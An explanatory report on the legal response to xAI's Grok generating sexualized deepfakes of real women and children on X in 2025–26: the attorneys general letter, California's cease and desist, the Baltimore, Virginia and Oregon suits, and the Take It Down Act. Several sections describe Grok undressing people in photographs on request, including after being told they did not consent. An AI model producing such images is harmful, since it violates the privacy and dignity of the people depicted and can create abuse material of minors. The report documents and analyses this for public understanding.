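# State action against Grok over sexual deepfakes: from the January 2026 attorneys general letter to the Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

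## What is Grok, who owns it, and what went wrong in the winter of 2025–26?

Grok is a chatbot and image generator made by xAI, the artificial intelligence company Elon Musk founded in 2023, and is built into the social network X, formerly Twitter. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users had Grok turn ordinary photographs of real people, most of them women and some of them children, into sexualized images, which Grok then posted publicly. Thirty-five state attorneys general wrote to xAI in January to demand an end to this. On 23 November 2026, two of the signatories, Jay Jones of Virginia and Dan Rayfield of Oregon, filed separate but coordinated lawsuits. By then xAI had become part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which is why SpaceX is a defendant. No court has yet tested the states' allegations.

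### The chatbot and its image tools

Grok has been built into X since December 2024. Users can open a dedicated tab or tag @Grok in a post, in which case the answer appears publicly in the same thread. Most of this use is harmless. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study of two million such conversations, cites earlier work which found that users mostly look things up, check facts and carry on arguments. Grok also has its own app and website, where conversations are private.

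On 4 August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, which makes pictures from a typed or spoken request and turns still pictures into short video clips with sound. ETCentric's *Grok Imagine from xAI Offers Video Generation, 'Spicy' Mode* (2025) listed it as available on X, in the Grok app and on the Grok website. Users could choose among four settings for animating a picture, and "spicy", also released on 4 August, was the one that allowed nudity. Only some paying subscribers had access until 7 August, when xAI made the tool free for everyone.

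At first, spicy mode worked only on pictures that Grok Imagine had generated, not on real photographs that users uploaded, as consumer advocates found when they tested it on 11 August. This limit offered little protection, because the generator could produce convincing likenesses of real people. A journalist at The Verge had already received topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift on first use, without asking for nudity. Both findings appear in the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), a letter of 14 August that fourteen other organisations also signed. The groups asked the attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, to investigate, and warned that xAI could lift the restriction on real photographs at any moment. The attorneys general therefore had a fairly specific warning more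 than four months before the trouble on X.

The images that flooded X that winter came mainly from Grok's ordinary photo editing feature, a button under every photograph on the site. That button prompted the first complaints. Much of the coverage confuses it with spicy mode, which is a setting in a separate video tool. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, the states allege that spicy mode itself lets a user turn an existing photograph of a person into a sexual image or video. That may well have become true after August.

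### Editing a stranger's photograph

Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025) reports that by April 2025 at the latest, users of X's mobile app could press and hold any image in a post and have Grok alter it. Around Christmas X brought the feature to its web version and made it conspicuous with an "Edit Image" icon that appeared when users hovered over anyone's picture. They typed the change they wanted into a box, and Grok returned the altered version within seconds. Musk advertised the button on 25 December with a video of someone adding two children to a photograph of a couple.

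PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reported that the image-editing feature was on by default, that nobody could opt out, and that the person in the photograph received no notice. Users could also get the same result by replying to someone's post, tagging @Grok and asking for the change. The early objections came largely from artists and photographers, some of whom said they would stop posting their work.

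According to Virginia's complaint, image generation and editing were released "to all users" in December 2025, and most accounts use that date. Given the April and August dates, editing seems to have begun earlier and become easy to find in December.

Programs that produce fake nudes existed before Grok, but Grok's generator sits inside a social network. Fontana and colleagues explain why this matters by listing what the maker of such an image formerly had to do: find a capable tool, obtain a photograph of the target, generate the fake in private, and then publish it somewhere else. Every step took some effort, and only the maker saw the picture before it was published. On X the photograph is already there, the tool sits beside it, and Grok's reply is a public post, so generating the image also publishes it. The reply appears in the thread under the original photograph, where the victim and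 the victim's followers are among the people most likely to see it. One woman wrote "Immediately delete this" under such an image of herself on 5 January.

The separate app is at least as serious a problem as Grok on X, even though it is private. In March, the City of Baltimore sued X, xAI and SpaceX under its own consumer protection ordinance. The city's *Complaint* (2026) cites WIRED reporting that the app and website produced imagery "vastly more explicit" than anything on X. The people in those pictures may never find out about them unless somebody circulates the files.

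Common ownership also raises a legal question. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that regulators had mostly not held social networks responsible for unlawful material that their users posted. In this case, the network's owner also supplied the AI tool that made the images.

### The surge

Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared two Grok images, one of himself in a bikini and one of a SpaceX rocket topped with a woman's undressed body. The best measure of what followed is a New York Times count of the pictures that the Grok account posted on X (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). The account posted 311,762 pictures in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times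 as many. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, estimated the number of sexualized images at roughly 3 million over a slightly longer period.

Baltimore's complaint gives a different chronology, in which the output of such images grew from August and then surged in mid-November, when xAI released Grok 4.1. The newspaper's counts fit a surge at the end of December much better, at least for pictures on X. They don't cover the app, where no outsider could count the images.

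On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that engagement over those days had been the highest in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

### NCII and CSAM

The letter and the lawsuits use two terms throughout. Nonconsensual intimate imagery, or NCII, means nude or sexual images of a real person, genuine or fabricated, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, means sexual imagery of minors, including AI-generated imagery where the law covers it. The definition of CSAM does not depend on consent, because a child cannot give it.

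Neither term means the same as "sexualized image", the phrase used in most of the counts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate classed a picture as sexualized if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. That definition presumably includes Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, to which he evidently did not object. A more serious problem is that a woman whose photo a stranger has edited to show her in a bikini without her consent may have no claim under the Take It Down Act, the 2025 federal law against publishing NCII, because lawyers typically read its word "intimate" to mean nude. The numbers of sexualized images, NCII images and images that break a particular law are therefore three different figures, and only the first is easy to estimate from a sample of pictures.

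### What the company changed

The first acknowledgement was a post on the Grok account: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." Fatimah (2026) reported it on 3 January in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. It is hard to know how much weight the post deserves, since the account ordinarily publishes whatever the chatbot generates. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) treated a statement from X's safety team, also of 3 January, as the first official response. The team held users responsible and announced no change to Grok. It said X would remove illegal content, suspend the accounts behind it and work with the police, and that people who prompted Grok to make such content would face the same consequences.

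The first real restriction came on 8 January, according to the Times. A day later, Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that Grok was telling most users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. The number of images fell sharply, though the standalone app remained free. A paywall makes some sense as a safeguard because paying users are easier to identify, but it leaves the function in place, and Baltimore and Virginia both fault the company for that.

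Indonesia on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January temporarily blocked Grok altogether.

On 14 January X announced two restrictions on Grok's images of real people. The @Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) noted that this applied to everyone, including paying subscribers. For generating new images of real people in bikinis, underwear and the like, X promised only a geoblock, which would switch the function off for users in places where such images are illegal. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, quotes both passages.

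Both parts applied only to Grok on X. About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that the @Grok account now largely ignored requests for bikinis, but the app and the website still let users generate sexual content in private. The courts are now being asked to decide whether the public could have understood from the announcement that the app and website were not covered. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), an Associated Press report on the lawsuits, says that Virginia calls the January statements "false, deceptive or misleading".

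X later added the opt-out that users had lacked in December. Briefly's *X quietly adds option to block Grok from editing uploaded media* describes it as a toggle that appears when someone uploads a picture or video. The problem continued even on X, where Fontana and colleagues were still finding sexualized images of real people among Grok's public replies in late February and March.

### How a rocket company came to own a chatbot

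Musk bought Twitter in late 2022 for about $44 billion and renamed it X in July 2023. xAI began as a separate company in March 2023. On 28 March 2025, it acquired X Corp., the company that runs the network, in an all-stock deal worth about $33 billion. Throughout the surge, xAI owned both Grok, which generated the images, and X, where they appeared, while SpaceX owned neither.

On 2 February 2026, SpaceX announced that it had acquired xAI, a deal that Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, called unconventional. Scientific American's *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI* reported that the deal brought rockets, the satellite internet service Starlink, X and Grok under one owner. Baltimore named SpaceX among the defendants when it sued in March.

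The name changed twice more. In May Musk said xAI would stop operating as a separate company and become SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI. ProPakistani's *Elon Musk's xAI Officially Rebrands as SpaceXAI* puts the official change five months after the acquisition, so around July. Then on 4 October Musk told a user on X that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) linked this to President Trump's wish to replace the phrase "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Musk gave no date for the change, but the new name was in use by 23 November. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) lists SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, among the defendants. SpaceXSI is the company that was called xAI during the events of the winter.

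### What an attorney general can do

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, and in most states voters elect one. The mildest way for the office to press a company is a letter, which can set out demands and draw attention but is not legally binding. An attorney general can also open an investigation, as Rob Bonta of California did into xAI on 14 January 2026, hours before X announced its new restrictions. State consumer protection laws generally let the office demand documents and sworn answers before filing a lawsuit, and ask a court to enforce the demand if the company refuses. An attorney general can also sue on the state's behalf, alone or with others. For example, a bipartisan coalition of attorneys general has taken Meta to trial over features of Facebook and Instagram that they say harm children, according to the Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General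 Jones Issues Statement at Start of Trial Against Meta*.

Suits under consumer protection law are civil, so they can lead to court orders and payments but not prison. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that Jones and Rayfield are seeking injunctions, which are court orders to stop the practices, as well as civil penalties, legal costs and the return of illegal profits. Civil penalties go to the state, and people whose photographs Grok altered would ordinarily have to sue for damages themselves. Some have begun to do so in a class action, alleging that Grok's tools turned childhood photographs into abuse material.

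## What did 35 attorneys general demand in January 2026?

On 23 January 2026, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI and asked how it would stop Grok from producing nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, remove the images Grok had already made, act against the users who had asked for them, and let people on X decide whether Grok may edit their content. The letter had no legal force. California, which did not sign it, had opened an investigation nine days earlier and then sent a formal demand that cited particular statutes.

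### Earlier warnings

The Consumer Federation of America asked for an investigation of Grok Imagine in August 2025 and asked again on 5 January, while the images were spreading across X. Winters (2026), in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, pointed out that the obstacles to using a real photograph that existed in August no longer protected anyone, because the Grok account would now undress people of any age on request.

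Winters, who directs the federation's work on AI and privacy, accused xAI of breaking privacy laws and laws against CSAM, NCII, and unfair and deceptive trade practices. Virginia and Oregon eventually sued under the trade practice laws. Winters also asked regulators not to accept that the AI had gone rogue, and blamed "foreseeable and purposeful choices by individuals at the company". The attorneys general made much the same argument eighteen days later.

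xAI had also heard from the attorneys general themselves. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to thirteen AI companies, including xAI, OpenAI, Google and Meta. That letter was about conversations, not pictures. Its examples included the suicides of two teenagers and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, all of which the attorneys general connected with chatbots. They wanted safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings to consumers, and they asked the companies to schedule meetings and commit to changes by 16 January 2026, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Virginia and Oregon both signed. When the trouble on X began, xAI therefore already owed these states an answer about the safety of its chatbot, although on a different subject.

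On 13 January, eight US senators also wrote to X and other AI companies for information about non-consensual "bikini" and "non-nude" images, as Data Privacy + Security Insider's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026) notes. The federal law against NCII probably does not cover these images.

### The meeting and the signatories

Representatives of xAI met a group of attorneys general a few days before the letter. Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania took part and then helped to write it. In his office's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI Demanding Change*, Sunday called the company's willingness to meet encouraging and hoped that further discussions would bring lasting changes. It is not clear whether the December letter or the images prompted the meeting. The company was already talking to the attorneys general, which helps to explain why their letter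 is more courteous than some of the press releases that went out with it. William Tong of Connecticut, for example, said in public that Musk and xAI had "unleashed this monster".

Attorneys General Tong of Connecticut, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, Sunday of Pennsylvania and Derek Brown of Utah led the effort, according to State AG Report's *AGs Demand xAI Do More to Stop Grok Deepfakes*. Two are Democrats and two are Republicans. Jackson and Brown had founded a bipartisan task force on AI in 2025. It first met the week before the letter, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Demanding xAI Stop Creating* (2026).

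The signatories came from 31 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and the US Virgin Islands. Virginia and Oregon signed the letter but did not lead it. California, Texas and Florida were among the states that did not sign. New York and Michigan announced the letter only on Monday 26 January, so some reports give that date. Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content* (2026) gives that date and also wrongly puts the number of states at 33.

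The Republican signatures, from Idaho, Kansas and Oklahoma, made it hard for xAI to attribute the letter to the politics of Musk's opponents. Oklahoma's Gentner Drummond called protecting children and other citizens from exploitation "non-negotiable" and told xAI to close "these dangerous loopholes" at once, as quoted in KRMG's *OK AG, along with 34 others, sign letter demanding Musk's xAI create* (2026).

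### "A feature, not a bug"

The attorneys general conceded that people can abuse other companies' AI tools too. But they wrote that Grok "merits special attention" because there was evidence that it had promoted and facilitated both the making and the public posting of these images, and because it had made all this "as easy as the click of a button". According to CNHI's *Pa.'s Sunday joins AGs' call on Musk's xAI to disable chatbot*, they added that states and technology companies had worked together for several years against "nudify" tools, programs that undress people in photographs, and that a well-known company was now offering the same function to everyone on a large social network, "at an enormous scale".

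The attorneys general then argued that the ability to make NCII "appeared to be a feature, not a bug". They said xAI had deliberately trained its text models to take part in explicit exchanges, given its image models a spicy mode, and repeatedly advertised these abilities as reasons to choose Grok.

This accuses xAI of less than the slogan suggests. Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, a law firm's analysis from the following week, notes that the attorneys general did not claim that xAI had designed Grok for malicious purposes. They expected the company to take reasonable responsibility once it knew about the harmful use. The argument also has a gap, because a company can want its product to make sexual pictures of invented adults without wanting it to undress real people, and spicy mode was not the tool behind most of the images on X. The editing button under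 other people's photographs is a better reason to blame xAI's design.

Announcing Oregon's lawsuit in November, Dan Rayfield repeated the slogan from January without its hedge, saying that the lack of safety measures "was considered a feature, not a bug" (Duncan, 2026, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*). The attorneys general had originally described how things looked, but Rayfield was now making a claim about what the company thought, which is harder to prove.

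The coalition relied on published research and journalism for its evidence. It cited an analysis of 20,000 images that Grok generated between Christmas and New Year, more than half of which showed people in minimal attire, "even those appearing to be children". The Daily Campus' *Attorney General Tong leads bipartisan action against AI chatbot Grok* (2026) quotes this sentence, which doesn't specify how many images showed children. Kelley Drye's summary therefore seems to go too far in describing thousands of such images of children. The coalition also referred to photorealistic images of "very young" people engaged in sexual activity. Jackson's office added the New York Times estimate that at least 41 percent of the 4.4 million pictures Grok posted in nine days, or about 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

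Some signatories described the allegations more cautiously than others. Wisconsin Attorney General Josh Kaul's office attributed the facts to media reports in *AG Kaul, Bipartisan Coalition of AGs Demand Action from xAI* (2026) and wrote "it is alleged" before the claims about children. Most of the other offices stated the same claims as facts. None had yet announced its own findings.

The attorneys general accepted that xAI's January restrictions appeared to have reduced the number of images, but they were "concerned that these efforts may not have completely solved the issues". They wanted assurances that the restrictions worked, would last, and would apply consistently. Three of their four demands follow from their argument that, because xAI had created these tools and let them "run rampant for a time", it "must do more than disable their use".

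### The four demands

The attorneys general asked xAI to tell them how it intended to meet the demands, so a detailed plan would have counted as an answer. Any plan xAI sent has not become public. The changes to Grok and X are the best available evidence of what the company did, and xAI made the most important ones before the letter arrived.

**Ending the capability.** The attorneys general wanted xAI to ensure that Grok could no longer produce NCII or CSAM. New York's version, which Caribbean Life reproduces, includes images of people in bikinis, underwear, revealing clothing or suggestive poses, if the person had not consented. That is more than many NCII laws forbid, but the attorneys general did not need a statute to request it. They also wanted the safeguards to do more than put the function behind a paywall, and to work "throughout X and the Grok platform", which includes the separate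 app and website. State AG Report lists this last point as a fifth request, which is why accounts of the letter differ on the number.

Taken literally, "no longer capable" means that a single bad image would breach the demand, and probably no image generator that can draw real people could meet it. A fairer test is whether ordinary users who ask for such pictures routinely get them. xAI's restrictions of 14 January brought Grok closer to passing that test, but they did not cover the app or the website, and Fontana and colleagues still found sexualized images of real people in Grok's public replies in late February and March. On that evidence, xAI had not met the demand two months after the letter, even on X, and Virginia and Oregon allege that it still has not.

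**Removing existing images.** The coalition asked xAI to eliminate the nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material that Grok had already produced. It complained that X had failed to honour users' requests to take such images down, which the Take It Down Act would require platforms to do from May. The demand went further than the Act, under which a victim has to find and report an image, because the attorneys general wanted the company to clear out the images itself. xAI was well placed to do so, at least on X, because the pictures there had all come from one account that it controlled. It would have had to search that account's output, delete what it found, and deal with files stored by the app. It could not have recalled copies that people had saved or posted elsewhere.

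According to CNHI, xAI said at the time that it already identified, removed and reported CSAM and enforced X's rules against nonconsensual sexual imagery. The company does not seem to have said how many of the images from December and January it deleted, or whether it looked for them without waiting for complaints.

**Acting against users.** The attorneys general asked xAI to suspend the people who had created these images and report them to the authorities where appropriate. The offices differed on which users this covered. *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, from the D.C. Attorney General's Office, refers to users who generated illegal content, while New York's wording covers everyone who made the images it had listed, including bikini images. X can suspend users for breaking its rules even when an image is legal, but there is little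 point in reporting them to the police for it.

This was the easiest demand for xAI to accept, since X's safety team had promised suspensions and cooperation with the police on 3 January. Blaming users also suited the company. It was still doing so in November, when SpaceXSI responded to the lawsuits by saying that people who try to create CSAM should be "prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law" (Barmann 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). The statement gives no number of accounts suspended or users reported. The attorneys general did not think the users' guilt excused the company. Sunday called the users' behaviour "all too predictable" and said xAI should have dealt with it before releasing the product.

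The attorneys general demanded that X users be able to decide whether Grok can edit their content. Under New York's version, users should at a minimum be able to easily stop the @Grok account from replying to their posts, or from editing their images when somebody else asks it to. This is the most concrete demand, and anyone with an X account can check whether the company has met it.

The opt-out that X later added meets part of the minimum the attorneys general demanded. It covers single uploads but does not block Grok's replies generally, and users have to know about it and remember to use it. The demand itself gave control to the person who posts a photograph, who is often not the person in it. It would not have helped a woman whose friend, employer or former partner puts her picture on X, and a stranger could still save a protected picture and upload it again. Only removing the capability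 would protect people in that position.

### A request without legal force

The letter was an informal request, though some reports wrongly called it a lawsuit. The attorneys general filed nothing in court and made no formal demand for documents, which xAI would have had to answer or challenge. Kelley Drye describes the four points as requests for information in a continuing dialogue, and notes that most of the signatories had announced no formal investigation. In its view, they were using "the power of the pen and press" to draw attention to the problem, as attorneys general sometimes do when they have no clear route to enforcement. The public announcements give no deadline for a reply, although New York and the District of Columbia asked for an immediate reply.

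The signatories warned that Grok's output might violate state and federal laws, both civil and criminal, on NCII and CSAM. Tong said they were "prepared to pursue all available legal remedies should this online abuse continue" (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Tong Demands Action from xAI*, 2026). xAI could ignore the letter without breaking any law, but it could not later claim that nobody had told it about the problem. What a company knew, and when, can matter a good deal in a lawsuit over misleading statements to consumers.

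### California and Arizona

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead announced a formal investigation of xAI on 14 January and urged the company in the meantime to make sure that "this goes no further", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported. Two days later he sent a cease and desist letter, which is a written demand to stop conduct that the sender considers illegal, usually with a warning that a lawsuit may follow. A company that ignores such a letter is not in contempt of court, because the letter is not a court order.

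The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) sets out three things xAI had to stop: creating or publishing sexually explicit digital material showing people who had not consented or who were minors; helping anyone else to do so; and creating, or helping to create, any image of a person who is or appears to be under 18 engaging in sexual conduct, including images made with AI. The ban on helping matters most for a company that blames its users, because it would apply even if a court decided that the user, not Grok, had created an image.

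Bonta cited four parts of California law: a civil code section on sexually explicit deepfakes, the penal code's provisions on CSAM, a penal provision on intimate images, and the state's unfair business practices law. The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk's AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that a deepfake law Bonta relied on had taken effect only two weeks earlier. Because his demand rested on statutes, it was narrower than the coalition's. It covered sexually explicit material and did not mention bikinis, searching the account to delete old images, or a setting for users. Like the coalition, Bonta acknowledged the steps xAI had taken that week.

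California also gave xAI five days, until 21 January, to confirm what it was doing. That was two days before the other attorneys general sent their letter. According to AI CERTs' *California's xAI Grok Ban Faces Global Heat* (2026), Bonta also required the company to preserve evidence. The state's own announcement does not mention this, but it would be a normal requirement for a company under investigation.

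| | 35 attorneys general, 23 January | California, 16 January |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Letter with requests for information | Cease and desist letter within an open investigation |
| Images covered | NCII and CSAM, with bikinis, underwear and suggestive poses in New York's wording | Sexually explicit material made without consent, and sexual images of minors |
| Legal basis | General reference to state and federal law | Named sections of California law |
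| Time to answer | "Immediately", with no date announced | Five days |

Despite this quicker start, California has not sued over Grok or said publicly whether xAI met the deadline. Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General investigation into xAI* (2026), an entry in a database of technology regulation, lists the case as under investigation and records nothing after the letter of 16 January. On 23 November, Barmann wrote that there had been no update since January. Bonta has been willing to sue AI companies in general. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) explains that his office sued OpenAI on 15 November, though over cybersecurity incidents. The Grok investigation may be continuing privately, or the January changes may have satisfied the state, but California has not indicated which.

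Arizona is the other state known to have opened an investigation that January. According to State AG Report, Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes opened it shortly before the coalition wrote its letter. Mayes also signed the letter, so Arizona was asking xAI to cooperate while investigating the company.

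## How did the dispute move from a letter to a threat of legal action?

Private individuals and the City of Baltimore sued Grok's owners months before any state did. California and other states had announced investigations, but the first public sign that Virginia might sue came in October 2026, when SpaceX told investors that the state was considering legal action. Virginia itself is not known to have published a warning. Virginia law normally requires the attorney general to give a company written notice before suing it, which is probably how SpaceX knew that a lawsuit might be coming.

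### Grok after the January restrictions

The attorneys general had asked xAI to assure them that its new restrictions worked and would last. In February, Reuters found that Grok still generated sexualized images of people even when users warned it that those people did not consent, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok AI's Creation of Child Sexual* (2026). This is worse than an ordinary lapse in moderation because an image generator usually has no information about whether the person in a photograph has consented, but in these tests the users had provided it.

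In mid-April NBC News found that Grok was still publicly generating sexualized images, including some of actors and pop stars. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reported that xAI's curbs appeared to have slowed the flow of abusive material but not stopped it. By then authorities in Canada, Britain, Brazil and France were also investigating. Ireland's data protection regulator had opened an inquiry in February, and on 20 April Musk ignored a summons from French prosecutors, who wanted to ask about matters including possible complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material.

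### Lawsuits by the people in the pictures

Claims Journal reports that by late November SpaceX faced more than a dozen lawsuits from individuals who say Grok generated nonconsensual sexual images of them, as adults or as minors. At least one is a class action, in which a few named people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. According to Stanciuc, its plaintiffs say Grok's tools turned their childhood photographs into abuse material.

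People in the photographs can bring such a claim even if they have since grown up, because federal law on CSAM protects any identifiable person whose image as a minor was used to make the picture. The class action form is a bigger obstacle, because a judge must find that the members' claims have enough in common before the case can proceed for the whole group. The plaintiffs can point to a shared tool and the same missing safeguards, but the company will probably answer that every picture began with a different photograph and a different user's request. People also can't sue over a picture they don't know exists, which favours those whose images appeared publicly on X over those whose images were made privately in the Grok app.

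These plaintiffs want compensation, so they generally have to prove that they suffered harm and that the company is responsible for it. By contrast, the Code of Virginia lets the attorney general sue to stop a deceptive practice without proving damages.

In a similar case in Britain, Jess Asato, a member of Parliament, is suing SpaceX over sexualized images of her that Grok users generated. The company denies the claims and argues that obviously fictitious, AI-generated content cannot breach anyone's right to privacy. SpaceX has also sued at least two people in the United States who it says misused Grok to create CSAM.

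In March, Baltimore claimed that the company had misled its customers. The argument about fictitious content, whatever its merits in a privacy case, would be of little use against that claim.

### Baltimore's suit

Baltimore sued on 24 March in the Circuit Court for Baltimore City and asked for a jury trial. The defendants are X Corp., which runs the social network, two companies that together made up xAI, and SpaceX, which had announced its purchase of xAI seven weeks earlier. Baltimore's lawyers told Reuters that the city, which has about 568,000 residents, was the largest to sue xAI over deepfakes.

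The city sued under its Consumer Protection Ordinance, which forbids unfair and deceptive trade practices, rather than under a law on sexual images. It built its case on the companies' own rules. X tells users that it prohibits nonconsensual sexual content and the sexual exploitation of children, and that it permits only consensual adult nudity. xAI's policies for Grok forbid sexualized depictions of real people and of minors. The city alleges that Grok made and distributed pictures that break these rules, and that the companies' assurances were therefore "false or misleading when made". It also accuses the companies of concealing important facts about Grok's risks and limitations.

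On this theory, the companies wronged Baltimore's X users, most of whom never appeared in a Grok image. The city says these users came across nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material simply by using a mainstream social network, and risked having Grok turn any photograph they posted of themselves or their children into a sexual deepfake. The city therefore doesn't need to identify the people in the images or show what each of them suffered.

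The theory can also apply to bikini pictures, which may fall outside the laws on intimate images. If a company has told customers that its product may not be used for sexualized depictions of real people, a bikini picture can make that statement misleading even if the picture itself is legal.

The argument is weakest on whether the rules were promises. A policy that tells users what they may not do does not obviously guarantee that the software will refuse to do it, and most social networks ban things their users do every day. Baltimore answers that Grok, the companies' own product, produced the forbidden content. It alleges that Grok generates sexualized images from very limited prompts, so that xAI's design choices shape the result more than the user's instructions do, and that Grok is therefore the creator of the images. The city plainly had in mind Section 230, the federal law that shields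 online services from liability for content provided by others.

Baltimore also relies on Musk's conduct. Musk commented "Perfect" on the Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini that he shared on 31 December. The city calls the picture a "public endorsement" of Grok's ability to make revealing edits of real people. It is good evidence that the head of the company knew what the tool could do and was happy to advertise it, but weaker evidence that he approved of undressing strangers.

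A local court can hear the case only if the companies have enough ties to Baltimore. The city says they advertised and supplied Grok there and can tell where their users are from internet addresses and similar data. X's January geoblock supports the second claim, since a company that can switch off a function in one country or state has some control over where it offers the product.

Baltimore wants civil penalties for each violation, restitution to consumers, and disgorgement, a court order to give up profits from unlawful conduct. It also wants an injunction requiring xAI to change design features that the city calls "exploitative". The complaint doesn't specify a total amount. Virginia and Oregon later brought the same kind of claim under their own consumer laws, so Baltimore's suit gave the company eight months' notice of the argument it would face from the states.

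### The Take It Down Act

The federal government gained a new power over X that spring, when the second main part of the Take It Down Act of 2025 came into force. The first part, which has applied since 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish NCII or threaten to, including AI-generated fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from genuine pictures. Federal prosecutors enforce this part, so X users who published such images during the winter surge could already face prosecution. The second part requires platforms to remove the images, but Congress gave companies a year to prepare, so X had no duty under the Act to remove anything during the surge.

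Since 19 May 2026, a person who finds an intimate image of themselves published on a platform without their consent has been able to send the platform a signed removal request. The request must identify the image, give contact details, and state in good faith that the person did not consent. The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours at most. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies that it knows of. A platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable for the removal even if the image turns out to be lawful, which gives it a reason to remove images in doubtful cases.

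The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty. It can treat a platform's failure to comply as a breach of its rules against unfair or deceptive practices, and seek civil penalties. Neither state attorneys general nor victims can sue a platform under the Act for ignoring removal requests, but a state that believes X is neglecting them can complain to the commission.

This is a real improvement for someone whose nude deepfake is on X, because before May she depended on X to apply its own rules. But the Act works much better against the older kind of abuse, in which somebody posts one picture and copies of it spread, than against abuse using Grok. According to Baltimore's complaint, Grok can produce up to four images from a single prompt in about three to five seconds. Different fakes made from the same photograph are not identical copies, so the victim would probably have to report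 each one, and the removal duty does not prevent another user from generating more.

The Act also does little or nothing for people shown in bikinis or in pictures that a user generates in the Grok app and keeps. Its definition of an intimate image covers exposed genitals, female nipples and the like, sexual acts, and sexual fluids on a person's body, but a large share of the requests on X were for bikini images. The removal duty applies to images that someone has published on a platform, so it does little about pictures kept in the app. Whether the app on its own counts as a platform under the Act is debatable, since the definition is aimed mainly at services that provide a forum for users' content.

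The attorneys general had asked xAI to stop Grok from making the images, which the Act does not require. Explaining the November lawsuits to Reuters, Jay Jones of Virginia said that "in the absence of federal action, AGs have stepped into the breach". He was speaking of technology companies in general. For NCII, the remark is a little unfair to Congress, which had passed a law on the subject, but it is accurate about image generators, because a state that wanted to change how Grok works had to use its own law.

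### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public that spring, and US securities law requires a company doing so to describe the risks it faces. The cover of SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the company confidentially submitted a first draft of its share-offering document on 30 March, six days after Baltimore sued. Reuters obtained a version of the document three weeks later.

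SpaceX acknowledged allegations that people had used its AI products to make explicit images of others without consent, or to show "children in sexualized contexts". It said that agencies around the world were "actively investigating and making inquiries" about social media and AI, including consumer protection and harmful content. It warned that these inquiries could lead to lawsuits, liability and government action, and could cause SpaceX to lose access to some markets, as had already happened. The company did not say which markets it had lost access to. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok in January, and Brazil had blocked X in 2024 in an unrelated dispute over a judge's order. Reuters noted that it was unclear whether the warning applied to SpaceX as a whole or only to xAI. The difference is large for investors because SpaceX also includes the rocket business and Starlink.

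It is easy to read too much into warnings like this, because companies list every serious risk their lawyers can think of. They do so partly because disappointed shareholders have a harder time suing over a risk the company disclosed. SpaceX was reporting allegations and admitted none of them.

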